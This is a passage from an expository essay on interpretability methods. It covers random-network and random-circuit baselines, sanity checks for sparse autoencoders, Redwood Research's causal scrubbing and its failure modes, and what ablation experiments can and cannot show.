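The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, an open language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer.

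The trained network's final layers beat those of the random copies by about 25 standard deviations, but the researchers describe the improvement as slight. The random copies all score nearly the same, so even a small gap amounts to many standard deviations. The trained layers do add some information about geography, but most of what the probe finds was there before the first layer. If the baseline had been guessing, all of it would have seemed to come from the network.

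### Baselines that nearly matched

The results are more awkward for sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools in the field. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active latent. Researchers train it to rebuild activations accurately with few active latents, and hope that each latent will correspond to something meaningful, such as legal language.

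Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of quality depend on the autoencoder having learned good directions. They took activations from trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and built three kinds of partly random autoencoder. One has random decoder directions that never change. Another has a random encoder that never changes, apart from its thresholds. The third, which they call soft-frozen, can adjust its decoder directions in training but has to keep them close to their random starting points. They report these scores:

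| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The residuals are tiny, and the last one is negative.

How bad this is for sparse autoencoders depends on how random the baselines are. A soft-frozen direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to about 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. A soft-frozen direction that starts out unrelated to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, which is a lot of learning for a "random" baseline. All three baselines also train whatever they don't freeze. The near-tie makes good scores on these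 measures poor evidence that trained autoencoders find anything real, but it doesn't prove that they find nothing, because the baselines learn too.

A second experiment strengthens the case against the measures, because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

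In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the transformers instead of the autoencoders, which they trained fully on the random transformers' activations. To score a latent, a language model reads passages that activate it and describes what the latent responds to. The model then uses this description to judge whether the right tokens have been marked in other passages.

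In the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In smaller models the trained network had a clearer lead. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored close to chance, so the scoring method does not always produce high scores. Unlike the control, the random transformers have a consistent vector for each token, which seems to be enough for latents that a language model can describe.

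Another measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The random baseline matches the trained network on whether a language model can describe a latent, but not on whether the latent responds to more than a particular word, and the second question is closer to what people want to know.

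Work on image models supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One common measure hardly changed, another failed on one of two datasets, and a third gave the untrained autoencoder the highest score. For their own test, they made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off accordingly. The score on this test fell almost to zero for the untrained autoencoder and random activations.

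### Random circuits

The usual baseline for a circuit is a random piece of the same network. For example, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sixteen short reports and asked which of two states, such as open or closed, more of them supported. Ablating eight attention heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random sets of eight, with the same number of heads in each layer, lowered it by 0.8 points.

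The residual of 7.4 points rules out the idea that removing any eight heads from those layers would do as much harm. Li and colleagues also chose the heads using prompts made of repeated symbols, so they did not simply pick the heads that mattered most for the reports. But they caution that an ablation can do damage just by disrupting the network, and they don't claim to have shown that their heads could do the task alone.

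Shi and colleagues turned comparisons of this kind into formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in small transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit and the circuits for completing repeated sequences (induction), documenting Python functions (docstring), and greater-than. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

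Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, each on 40–60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the score of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge (a connection between two components) should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

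The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three.

These standards are severe. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit whose logit difference was slightly below the model's on every prompt would fail. Passing equivalence or independence is also limited evidence, because it means only that the data don't contradict the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not work out how often an imperfect circuit would pass.

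Their more flexible tests use random circuits as the reference. They built each one by tracing random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit had a certain number of edges. They drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits, at a significance level of 0.05. To pass, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit better than exactly 90% of all random circuits would still beat 95 or more of the 100 about 6% of the time.

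The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, but the induction and docstring circuits passed only when the random circuits contained no more than about 30%.

Outperforming random circuits that contain about 90% of the model's edges is good evidence that the published circuits contain edges that matter, but weaker evidence that they contain the right edges and no others. If a task needs 50 particular edges, and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9, it keeps all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so nearly every random circuit would lack something essential. This estimate is rough because Shi and colleagues sampled whole paths, not individual edges.

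The greater-than and IOI circuits contain quite a few edges that aren't needed. When Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first, the greater-than circuit could lose about half of its edges and the IOI circuit about a fifth with little loss of faithfulness. So a smaller circuit remains a rival explanation for each task, and the comparison with random circuits could not have ruled it out.

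The researchers also did the reverse and knocked out the circuits. For all four circuits from trained models, this did more harm than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone.

This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with key tokens changed, such as 1901 instead of 1973, but not when they used zero ablation. One possible reason is that replacing every activation gives the model's normal answer to the other prompt, while replacing only those in the circuit leaves a mixture of two prompts that the model would never produce by itself. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit should not be judged only by how much harm knocking it out does, especially with this kind of replacement.

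*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. The study tested five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then other words, then the start of the first sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers varied how common the words were. They ran an automated search three times in each of five conditions, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all. Every circuit beat all 100 of its baselines, which were random sets of the same number of edges.

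But two circuits for the same model shared, on average, only 37% to 79% of their combined edges, depending on the model. Even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits. The differences mattered little for the task. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one range of word frequencies improved performance on the other ranges almost as much as on that range. In the four larger models, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

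If 15 different circuits all beat the baseline, beating it is not a reason to prefer one of them to the others. Someone who had run the search only once would have found one circuit with an excellent residual and might have called it "the" copying circuit.

The baseline was also easy to beat, because the random sets did not have to form connected paths. In the largest model, where the circuits kept about 2.8% of the edges, a given path of three edges would survive in a random set about once in 45,000 draws. Most of the random sets probably could not carry the information at all.

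Published circuits also differ from random ones in that somebody searched for them. A search that keeps whatever matters most to the output should beat a random draw in almost any network. A fairer comparison would run the same search on random networks and measure how good the resulting circuits are. The dead-salmon test does this for probes, and it could do the same for circuits. Some circuits found in random networks would probably pass for explanations, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found several incompatible explanations even in random networks.

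### Which rivals each null model can exclude

Null models differ in how much of the real system they preserve. The more a null model preserves, the more rival explanations its failure generally rules out, because whatever it shares with the real system cannot explain the residual. The table lists null models roughly from weak to strong.

| Null model | Rival that its defeat can exclude | Rival that it leaves open |
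|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The activations contain no information about the target | The information comes straight from the input words |
| Random edges of the same number | Any set of edges this large would do | Any connected circuit would do |
| Random connected circuits | Any connected circuit this large would do | A search would find as good a circuit in an untrained network |
| Random network, same method | The method gives this result for any network of this design | The information was already in the trained embeddings |
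| Random layers, trained embeddings | The information was already in the trained embeddings | The layers learned a different mechanism |
| Network with a known rival mechanism | That particular rival | Every other learned mechanism |

The order is only approximate, because some of these baselines test different claims. A random circuit tests which part of a network produces the behaviour, while a random network tests whether training was needed at all. Control tasks and partly random autoencoders are also hard to place in the order. A control task tests what the probe could have memorised, and a partly random autoencoder tests whether the learned directions were necessary.

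A null model can also keep part of the claimed mechanism it is supposed to lack. It may then match the real system even though the mechanism is genuine, as may have happened with the soft-frozen autoencoders. When a baseline does as well as the real system, it is worth checking what the baseline could still learn.

None of the random baselines can rule out a rival mechanism that the network learned in training. "Boost the name seen once" is such a rival for IOI. Random circuits and random networks would presumably lack that mechanism just as they lack the published one, so their failure supports both explanations equally.

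To tell two learned mechanisms apart, researchers need to know that their test would give different results for each. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this for their own methods by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Using their methods, they then found that the two circuits differed in function as well as in structure, which they had not found for the circuits that copy common and rare words. This makes it more believable that the circuits for common and rare words compute the same thing, at least at the level of connections between components. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

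## Causal scrubbing and what passing or failing it shows

Beating a random baseline is weak evidence about which learned mechanism a network uses. A more direct test is to work out what an explanation implies about the network's activations and check whether it holds. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this into a general procedure. If an explanation is right, many of the network's activations should be interchangeable, so researchers swap all of these at once and measure how much performance drops.

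Causal scrubbing is still used. Barez and colleagues list it as one of two popular ways to check a circuit causally. The other is interchange interventions, for which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) supply a theory in *Causal Abstraction*. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

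### Two graphs and a mapping

To apply the method, researchers write their explanation in three parts:

1. A graph of the model. Its nodes are pieces of the computation, such as attention heads, and its arrows show which piece feeds into which.
2. A smaller interpretation graph. Its nodes are features that a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
3. A mapping that pairs each node of the interpretation graph with one node of the model graph. If an arrow joins two interpretation nodes, an arrow must also join their partners in the model.

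The explanation implies that any model node without a counterpart in it is unimportant. Researchers may redraw the model graph, for example by splitting an attention head's output into two parts that sum to it, as long as the redrawn model gives the same outputs.

The mapping implies only that the activation does the same job on every input whose first number is greater than 3, without specifying what the activation looks like. Redwood Research acknowledges that this claim is weaker than the one people usually have in mind, and that testing it won't rule out every incorrect explanation.

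In Redwood's example, a model receives three numbers and has to output "true" or "false". According to the explanation, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D checks whether at least one passed. Node C also feeds into D but is unimportant, and so is the third number. The table compares two inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4).

| Node | Feature | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Can we swap the activations? |
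|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | true | true | yes |
| B | Second number above 3 | true | false | no |
| C | None | | | yes |
| D | At least one above 3 | true | true | yes |

Swapping A's activations treats the difference between 5 and 8 as irrelevant. If the model uses how far the number exceeds 3, the swap may hurt its performance, and the explanation should score lower as a result. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, adopted this standard from Chan and colleagues. They held that, besides knowing when a feature is active, one must either explain its strength or claim that the strength doesn't matter. To test that claim, they forced every node of their models to take one of only two values and measured how well the models still did their tasks.

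### Resampling from the output backwards

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it draws a random replacement from all the inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. For the input (5, 6, 7), one run might go like this:

1. D should be true, so the algorithm picks a random input for which D is true, say (8, 0, 4).
2. A and B now have to match (8, 0, 4) and not the original input. For A, the algorithm needs a first number above 3 and picks (9, 2, 1). For B, it needs a second number of 3 or less and picks (1, 3, 6). C can take its activation from any input.
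3. Only the first number matters to A, so A receives the 9 together with a second and third number from some other random input. B receives the 3, again with random companions.
4. The model computes D from these three activations, and the researchers compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

B's activation now comes from a 3 instead of the original second number, 6. The table didn't allow that swap with everything else unchanged, but it is legitimate here because A alone is enough to keep D true.

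If the explanation is correct, the model should still output "true" despite this patchwork. The researchers repeat this for many inputs and average the loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are, to get one number for the whole explanation.

An explanation in which everything matters allows no swaps, so it passes trivially. Each further claim allows more swaps and gives the explanation more chances to fail. A score therefore means little without knowing how many claims the explanation contains.

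### The score and the parenthesis checker

Redwood converts the scrubbed loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − model's own loss)

As with the normalised faithfulness score, 0% means matching the baseline and 100% means matching the original model. The figure can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't really a fraction.

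The first test case was a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each and is correct on 99.99% of random sequences. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the correct answers, so that each output was scored against the answer to another sequence. The loss was 0.0003 for the model and 4.30 for the baseline.

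They tested three claims:

- **Claim 1.** Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence has as many open as closed parentheses and starts with an open one. The other checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.
- **Claim 2.** The two counting heads get their information from the first position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of open parentheses.
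- **Claim 3.** The remaining head does its check separately at every position.

| Claims tested together | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, as one would expect if the explanation had small errors in several places. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were "reasonably, but not completely, accurate".

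These percentages look better than they are. About 26% of the test sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on Redwood's scale. That is much higher than the full explanation's score and about the same as the score for claims 1 and 2.

The baseline is so low because the real model is almost certain of every answer, and this kind of loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The choice is defensible because the researchers wanted to explain the model's confident answers, and the scrubbed model remains confident while making some mistakes. Reducing its confidence would probably bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. But the score depends on both the model's confidence and the quality of the explanation, so 72% doesn't mean that the researchers have found 72% of the mechanism.

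A control experiment is more informative. The early head that records the proportion of open parentheses is central to Claim 2. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its output on a random sequence, the score fell from 88% to 84%, so only four of the 88 points depended on the head passing on the right information. The drop was too large to be sampling noise, so the head matters, but anyone who saw only the 88% would have overestimated the evidence for its role.

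### The naive induction account and its successor

The second test case was induction in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the name "Keller", which the model splits into "Kel" and "ler". When "Kel" turns up again, a model that does induction will predict "ler".

On the standard account, a head in the first layer records at the position of "ler" that "Kel" came just before it. At the second "Kel", an induction head in the second layer finds a position with that record and copies the token there. An attention head finds such a match by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and it copies the value from the position that matches. So the naive account claims that the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the tokens, and that their keys come only from the head that attends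 to the previous token.

The companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes the tests in detail. The model's loss was 0.160 on texts chosen because induction often helps with them. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated texts. These two losses were the end points of the scale. The researchers scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then all together, first for the naive account and then for a series of edited versions.

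| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Scrubs them again, but treats three as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

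These scores aren't comparable with the parenthesis scores, because a different baseline counts as 0%. The naive account's 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If the baseline had instead come from shuffling the answers, and that had given a loss of 5 (an invented but modest figure for a language model), the naive account would have recovered 99%.

Here the naive account is the shortcut, and its edited successor is the favoured explanation. The naive account's failure gives the successor little support by itself, because it also supports any other account that adds routes into the induction heads, even the wrong routes. Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so the low score should not have changed their beliefs much.

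The successor's score of 86% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers reached it by editing the account "using the scrubbed expectation as a guide". They looked at what was missing, let more information through and checked whether the score rose. The first three edits relaxed the account, which usually raises the score whether or not the added routes are the right ones. Such a search would probably have produced a respectable score even if some of the edits misdescribed the network, so the account did not pass what Mayo calls a severe test.

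Some details count in the successor's favour. The attention patterns gave a reason for the edits, since they showed that certain first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. The researchers also tried other sets of positions before settling on the last three tokens. The final edit was risky because it made definite claims about four heads that had been left unscrubbed. This allowed many more swaps, but the score fell by only five points.

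A better test would have been to fix the successor in advance and then scrub a second model trained from a different random start. It would also help to know how well other accounts do when they let through the same amount of information by different routes.

The defeat shows that the standard explanation is seriously incomplete for this model. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, drew that lesson in a later review below the Redwood Research post, describing the project's core contribution as negative results about interpretability.

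### How a wrong explanation can pass

A correct explanation should score well under causal scrubbing. But a good score favours an explanation over the catch-all only if wrong explanations usually score badly, and several kinds don't.

**Errors can cancel out.** Suppose a model should compute XOR, which is 1 if two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same, but it just returns the first bit. Someone then proposes that the model returns the second bit. Under that explanation, any two inputs with the same second bit are interchangeable, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first.

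| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the explanation appears to recover 100% of the performance, although it names the wrong bit. Scrubbing makes the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two. (Strictly speaking, shuffling the answers also gives an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered becomes 0 ÷ 0.)

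A model that does much better than chance can have the same problem. Suppose the input is three digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the task is to add all four numbers. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false explanation is that it ignores the last number. Scrubbing then replaces the last number at random:

- Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2.
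- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which happens to correct the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is again 2. Shuffling the answers gives an error of about 6, so this time the formula works and loss recovered is exactly 100%. But the result depends on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the loss would rise from 4 to 6 and the explanation would fail.

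In both cases the model makes mistakes that scrubbing can accidentally repair. Scrubbing can't improve a model that makes no errors, so this kind of cancellation is mainly a danger when the model is poor at the task.

**Different computations can give the same outputs.** If x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 9, checking whether 1/x < 1/y always gives the same answer as checking whether x > y. A model might do the first check while the explanation has a single node for the second. Causal scrubbing can't detect the difference, because it tests only which inputs give a node the same value. Similarly, the explanation "this part sorts the list" fits any sorting method. The difference can matter on new data. If x = 2 and y = −1, then x > y is true but 1/x < 1/y is false.

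Causal scrubbing can distinguish between computations that give the same output if the explanation specifies the intermediate steps. Suppose a model adds four digits from left to right, storing each partial sum. All 24 orders of adding the digits give the same total, but an explanation with the wrong order implies the wrong partial sums, so its swaps would corrupt the result. Only the true order and the one that exchanges the first two digits leave the loss at zero.

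Two features that always vary together in the data divide the inputs into the same groups and so allow the same swaps. For instance, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on a signal about position, which might represent where the repeated name first occurred or where the name that occurs only once is. In an ordinary IOI prompt, one of these names comes first and the other second, so either position determines the other. Causal scrubbing on these prompts would give both descriptions the same score.

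Features that only tend to occur together cause a milder form of the problem. In an earlier version of claim 1 about the parenthesis checker, the two counting heads checked only whether the numbers of open and closed parentheses were equal. That version recovered 88%. Adding the check for an open parenthesis at the start raised the score to 93%, but the researchers could not have told from the 88% alone that a condition was missing.

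**The data may contain nothing to swap.** If only one text in the dataset has a particular name in three particular places, its only equivalent input is itself. The swap then changes nothing, so that part of the explanation passes by default.

**The explanation can omit something that works against the behaviour.** The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are one example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying heads contribute 3 to a model's logit difference, inhibitory heads contribute −1, and a mechanism that nobody has found contributes 1. The total is 3. If an explanation includes only the copying heads, scrubbing randomises the other two contributions, which average to about zero. The scrubbed logit difference is still about 3, so the explanation seems complete although it omits two of the three parts.

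**Scrubbing can remove harmful noise.** Two terms in a network may share the same random error. If the explanation treats them as separate, the algorithm samples them from different inputs, so their errors partly cancel and the model improves. Redwood's researchers saw something similar in the parenthesis checker. An early version of claim 3 recovered 77%. They made it more specific by splitting the input to the depth-checking head into parts and sampling them separately. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose to 84%. They decided that the improvement was spurious, because separate sampling had removed stray signals that the explanation did not account for.

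### Why a low score is hard to read

A few months after the post appeared, a co-author wrote in a comment that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers, and that they were now "pretty confused" about this. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With scores like 20% or 50%, they found it plausible that the explanations were good enough to be useful, but also plausible that the explanations were "so wrong as to be basically useless".

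Part of the difficulty is that small faults add up. The full explanation of the parenthesis checker combines activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of which feed into the depth-checking head. That head classifies a sequence as unbalanced if there is a problem at any position. Suppose 2% of the swapped positions carry a sign of imbalance that the explanation leaves out. Across 40 positions, the chance of at least one such sign is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Scrubbing with an explanation that is right about 98% of positions could therefore make the model answer incorrectly on more than half of the balanced sequences.

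The induction scores show the same pattern. For the naive account, multiplying the separate scores for queries, keys and values gives 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 36%, and the joint score was 35%. The product is within two points of the joint score for all five accounts in the table. A joint score of 35% could therefore come from three partly correct claims or from one that is badly wrong, and only the separate tests can distinguish the two cases.

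The strict rule for swaps adds to the problem. If a node represents a continuous quantity, the method allows swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value. Researchers may then describe the quantity more coarsely just to have enough inputs to swap, and the coarser description lowers the explanation's score. Redwood Research acknowledges an inconsistency, since it requires exact equality for swaps but accepts explanations that only roughly preserve performance.

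Another commenter on the post, however, applied a version of the method to small networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that the published explanation held up quite well. This makes it harder to dismiss the low scores elsewhere as a quirk of the method. Shlegeris still considers loss recovered the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. He thinks most people's explanations are bad, and suspects that they rarely use the measure because it is a nuisance to implement and makes their explanations look bad. He would now rather judge such work by whether it helps with practical tasks.

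### Stricter comparisons and the problem of noise

The simplest remedy for cancelling errors is to compare losses input by input. In the XOR example, scrubbing changes the error by 0.5 on every input. In the addition example, it lowers the average error from 2 to 1 when the last number is +1 and raises it from 2 to 3 when the last number is −1. In both examples, these changes cancel out in the overall average. Changes could still cancel within a single input if some swaps raised its loss as much as others lowered it, but that is less likely.

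One can also compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, ignoring the right answers. This catches the XOR and addition examples too, since the outputs change, but it does not catch every omission. Suppose a network computes sin(x) with three components, two that output sin(x) and one that outputs −sin(x). An explanation that includes only one of the positive components would pass, because the algorithm gives all the unimportant inputs to a node the same random replacement. The other two components therefore cancel, and the output never changes.

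Researchers disagree about whether the direct comparison is too harsh. For example, suppose a network should compute x² + y² but has only one neuron, and outputs (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy instead. Let x and y be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The proposed explanation is that the network computes the sum of squares, and that the term 2xy is just noise from squeezing two features into one neuron.

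Scrubbing replaces 2xy with its value on another input. The average squared error against the right answer is 4 both before and after the swap, so the explanation recovers all of the loss. But the average squared difference between the old and new outputs is 8, so the explanation does very badly when the outputs are compared directly.

This verdict is wrong if the aim is to explain the network's average performance. The explanation already accounts for how much the noise worsens performance, so it doesn't need to predict the error on each input. A direct comparison would also require researchers to explain every output of an untrained network, even though such a network does nothing interesting.

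However, what looks like noise on one dataset may be systematic on another. If x and y were always equal, the network would output 4x² instead of the correct 2x², and the 2xy term would make up half of its output. Similarly, a rarely used rule that has no net effect on the test data might be crucial or disastrous on other data. Researchers who are allowed to dismiss any discrepancy as harmless noise can also defend a poor explanation indefinitely.

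The second position seems better for most mechanistic explanations, because they are usually meant to describe what the network computes and not only its average loss on one dataset. Researchers don't need to explain every bit of noise, but they should check that it is noise, for instance by repeating the test on inputs where the supposed noise would line up. Reporting both comparisons would at least show how much an explanation's score depends on the question.

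### An adversary who may refine the explanation

Redwood proposes catching false explanations by letting an adversary add to them. The adversary can point out further structure in the network, which scrubbing must then preserve. If the explanation already covers everything that matters, these additions should hardly change the score.

In the invented example with the copying heads, the adversary would add the inhibitory heads, which would lower the scrubbed logit difference from 3 to 2. The explanation's defenders would then have to find the source of the missing 1. For the parenthesis checker, the adversary could require the separately sampled parts to come from the same input again, which would undo the spurious rise from 77% to 84%. In the sin(x) example, adding the second positive component would disrupt the cancellation.

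The adversary can also show that the XOR explanation is wrong by forbidding the swap between 01 and 11 while allowing the one between 00 and 10. The model then makes its usual error of 1 on both 01 and 11 and an average error of 0.5 on 00 and 10, so the overall error rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model returned the second bit, no choice of swaps could have changed the error.

This doesn't work for the addition example. No matter how the adversary divides the inputs into groups, random swaps within a group leave the average of the last number unchanged, so the average error stays at 2. A more aggressive adversary could choose the replacements instead of only restricting them, and always substituting +1 for the last number would raise the average error to 3. But searching for the worst replacement would also count against good explanations, because almost any approximate explanation fails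 under some swap.

Under the proposal, two people may divide up the same network in incompatible ways, and Redwood's researchers had no general method for combining the two graphs into one. They also doubted that any efficient procedure could reject all false explanations. They thought that an interpretability explanation, unlike a mathematical proof, could always be defeated by a later argument.

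*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method that makes scores like these more reliable but isn't meant to settle whether the explanation is right. It calculates confidence bounds that remain valid even when researchers check their results repeatedly and stop as soon as they like what they see. Researchers can also find failures faster by concentrating on swaps that seem likely to fail. The method then reweights the results to estimate the average over the original mix of swaps, so the addition example would still score 100%.

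Asiaee also shows that the result of a test depends heavily on the choice of swaps. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, he kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer and compared the reduced network with the full one while swapping activations between images. When he swapped each unit with a probability of 0.1, a network with 256 randomly chosen units gave the same answer as the full network 95.4% of the time. With a probability of 0.5, agreement fell to 52.1%. The random choice would therefore pass a 90% threshold, with a statistical guarantee, at the lower swap probability and miss it by a wide margin at the higher one.

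For IOI in GPT-2 small, he measured how much of the normal logit difference returned when he restored a circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt. A circuit of three name movers recovered 96.4% and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, both with certified lower bounds above 95%. The bounds make it very unlikely that either score is a sampling accident, but they are not evidence that the other ten heads do nothing.

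## Whether an ablation test can be trusted to defeat an alternative

Causal scrubbing takes a lot of work, and most studies use simpler ablation tests. Researchers ablate either a component or everything outside a proposed circuit, then check whether the network can still do the task. Both tests can wrongly reject a true explanation, because an ablation also changes the conditions under which the rest of the network operates. Failing either test is therefore weaker evidence against an alternative explanation, and for most ablation experiments nobody knows how often this error occurs.

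### What follows from a drop in performance

A drop in performance after ablating a head shows that the head matters but not what it does, as with the IOI name movers. Part of the drop may also come from disturbing the rest of the network.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but permanently destroying the region impaired it only for a while. They attribute this to sudden silencing also disrupting the circuits downstream of the region. Someone who had done only the silencing experiment would have overestimated how much the region itself contributes to song.

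An ablation is more like the silencing than the lesion, because the network's weights stay fixed and later layers can't adapt to the missing input. The nearest equivalent of a lesion would be to remove the head, train the network a little more and test it again. A recovery would be ambiguous, though, because the network might have learned a new way to do the task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that an ablation may put a network into a state that no input could produce. Training would not have optimized the network's responses to such states.

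One remedy is to look for a specific change instead of general damage. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, Pythia-410M was given 200 symbols, some B and the rest C. The researchers measured how much its preference between two answer words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They first set the outputs of selected heads to zero and checked how much of the shift disappeared. Then they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count, and checked whether the preference moved as far as it does when the count itself changes. General damage is unlikely to produce that shift.

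When all the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift, and swapping its output reproduced the shift to within 3%. When all the Cs came first, zeroing even 12 heads removed only 66% of the shift, and swapping their outputs reproduced it only to within 24%.

### Why a small drop proves little

If ablating a component has no effect, the component may be unused, or something else may have made up for its loss. One network might do a task as long as either component A or component B works, while another might need both.

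| Ablated | Either A or B is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | right | right |
| A | right | wrong |
| B | right | wrong |
| A and B | wrong | wrong |

A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the "either" network, even though the network can't do the task without at least one of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends also running such experiments in the other direction, by starting from a corrupted prompt, on which the network fails, and restoring one component's normal activation. In the "either" network, restoring A or B alone brings back the right answer, so this method finds both. In the network that needs both, restoring one does nothing, so ordinary ablation works better.

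Ablation therefore tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. A is sufficient but not necessary in the "either" network, and necessary but not sufficient in the other.

Brains have similar arrangements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques in animals, describes two brain regions, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing one region impairs these movements only temporarily, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

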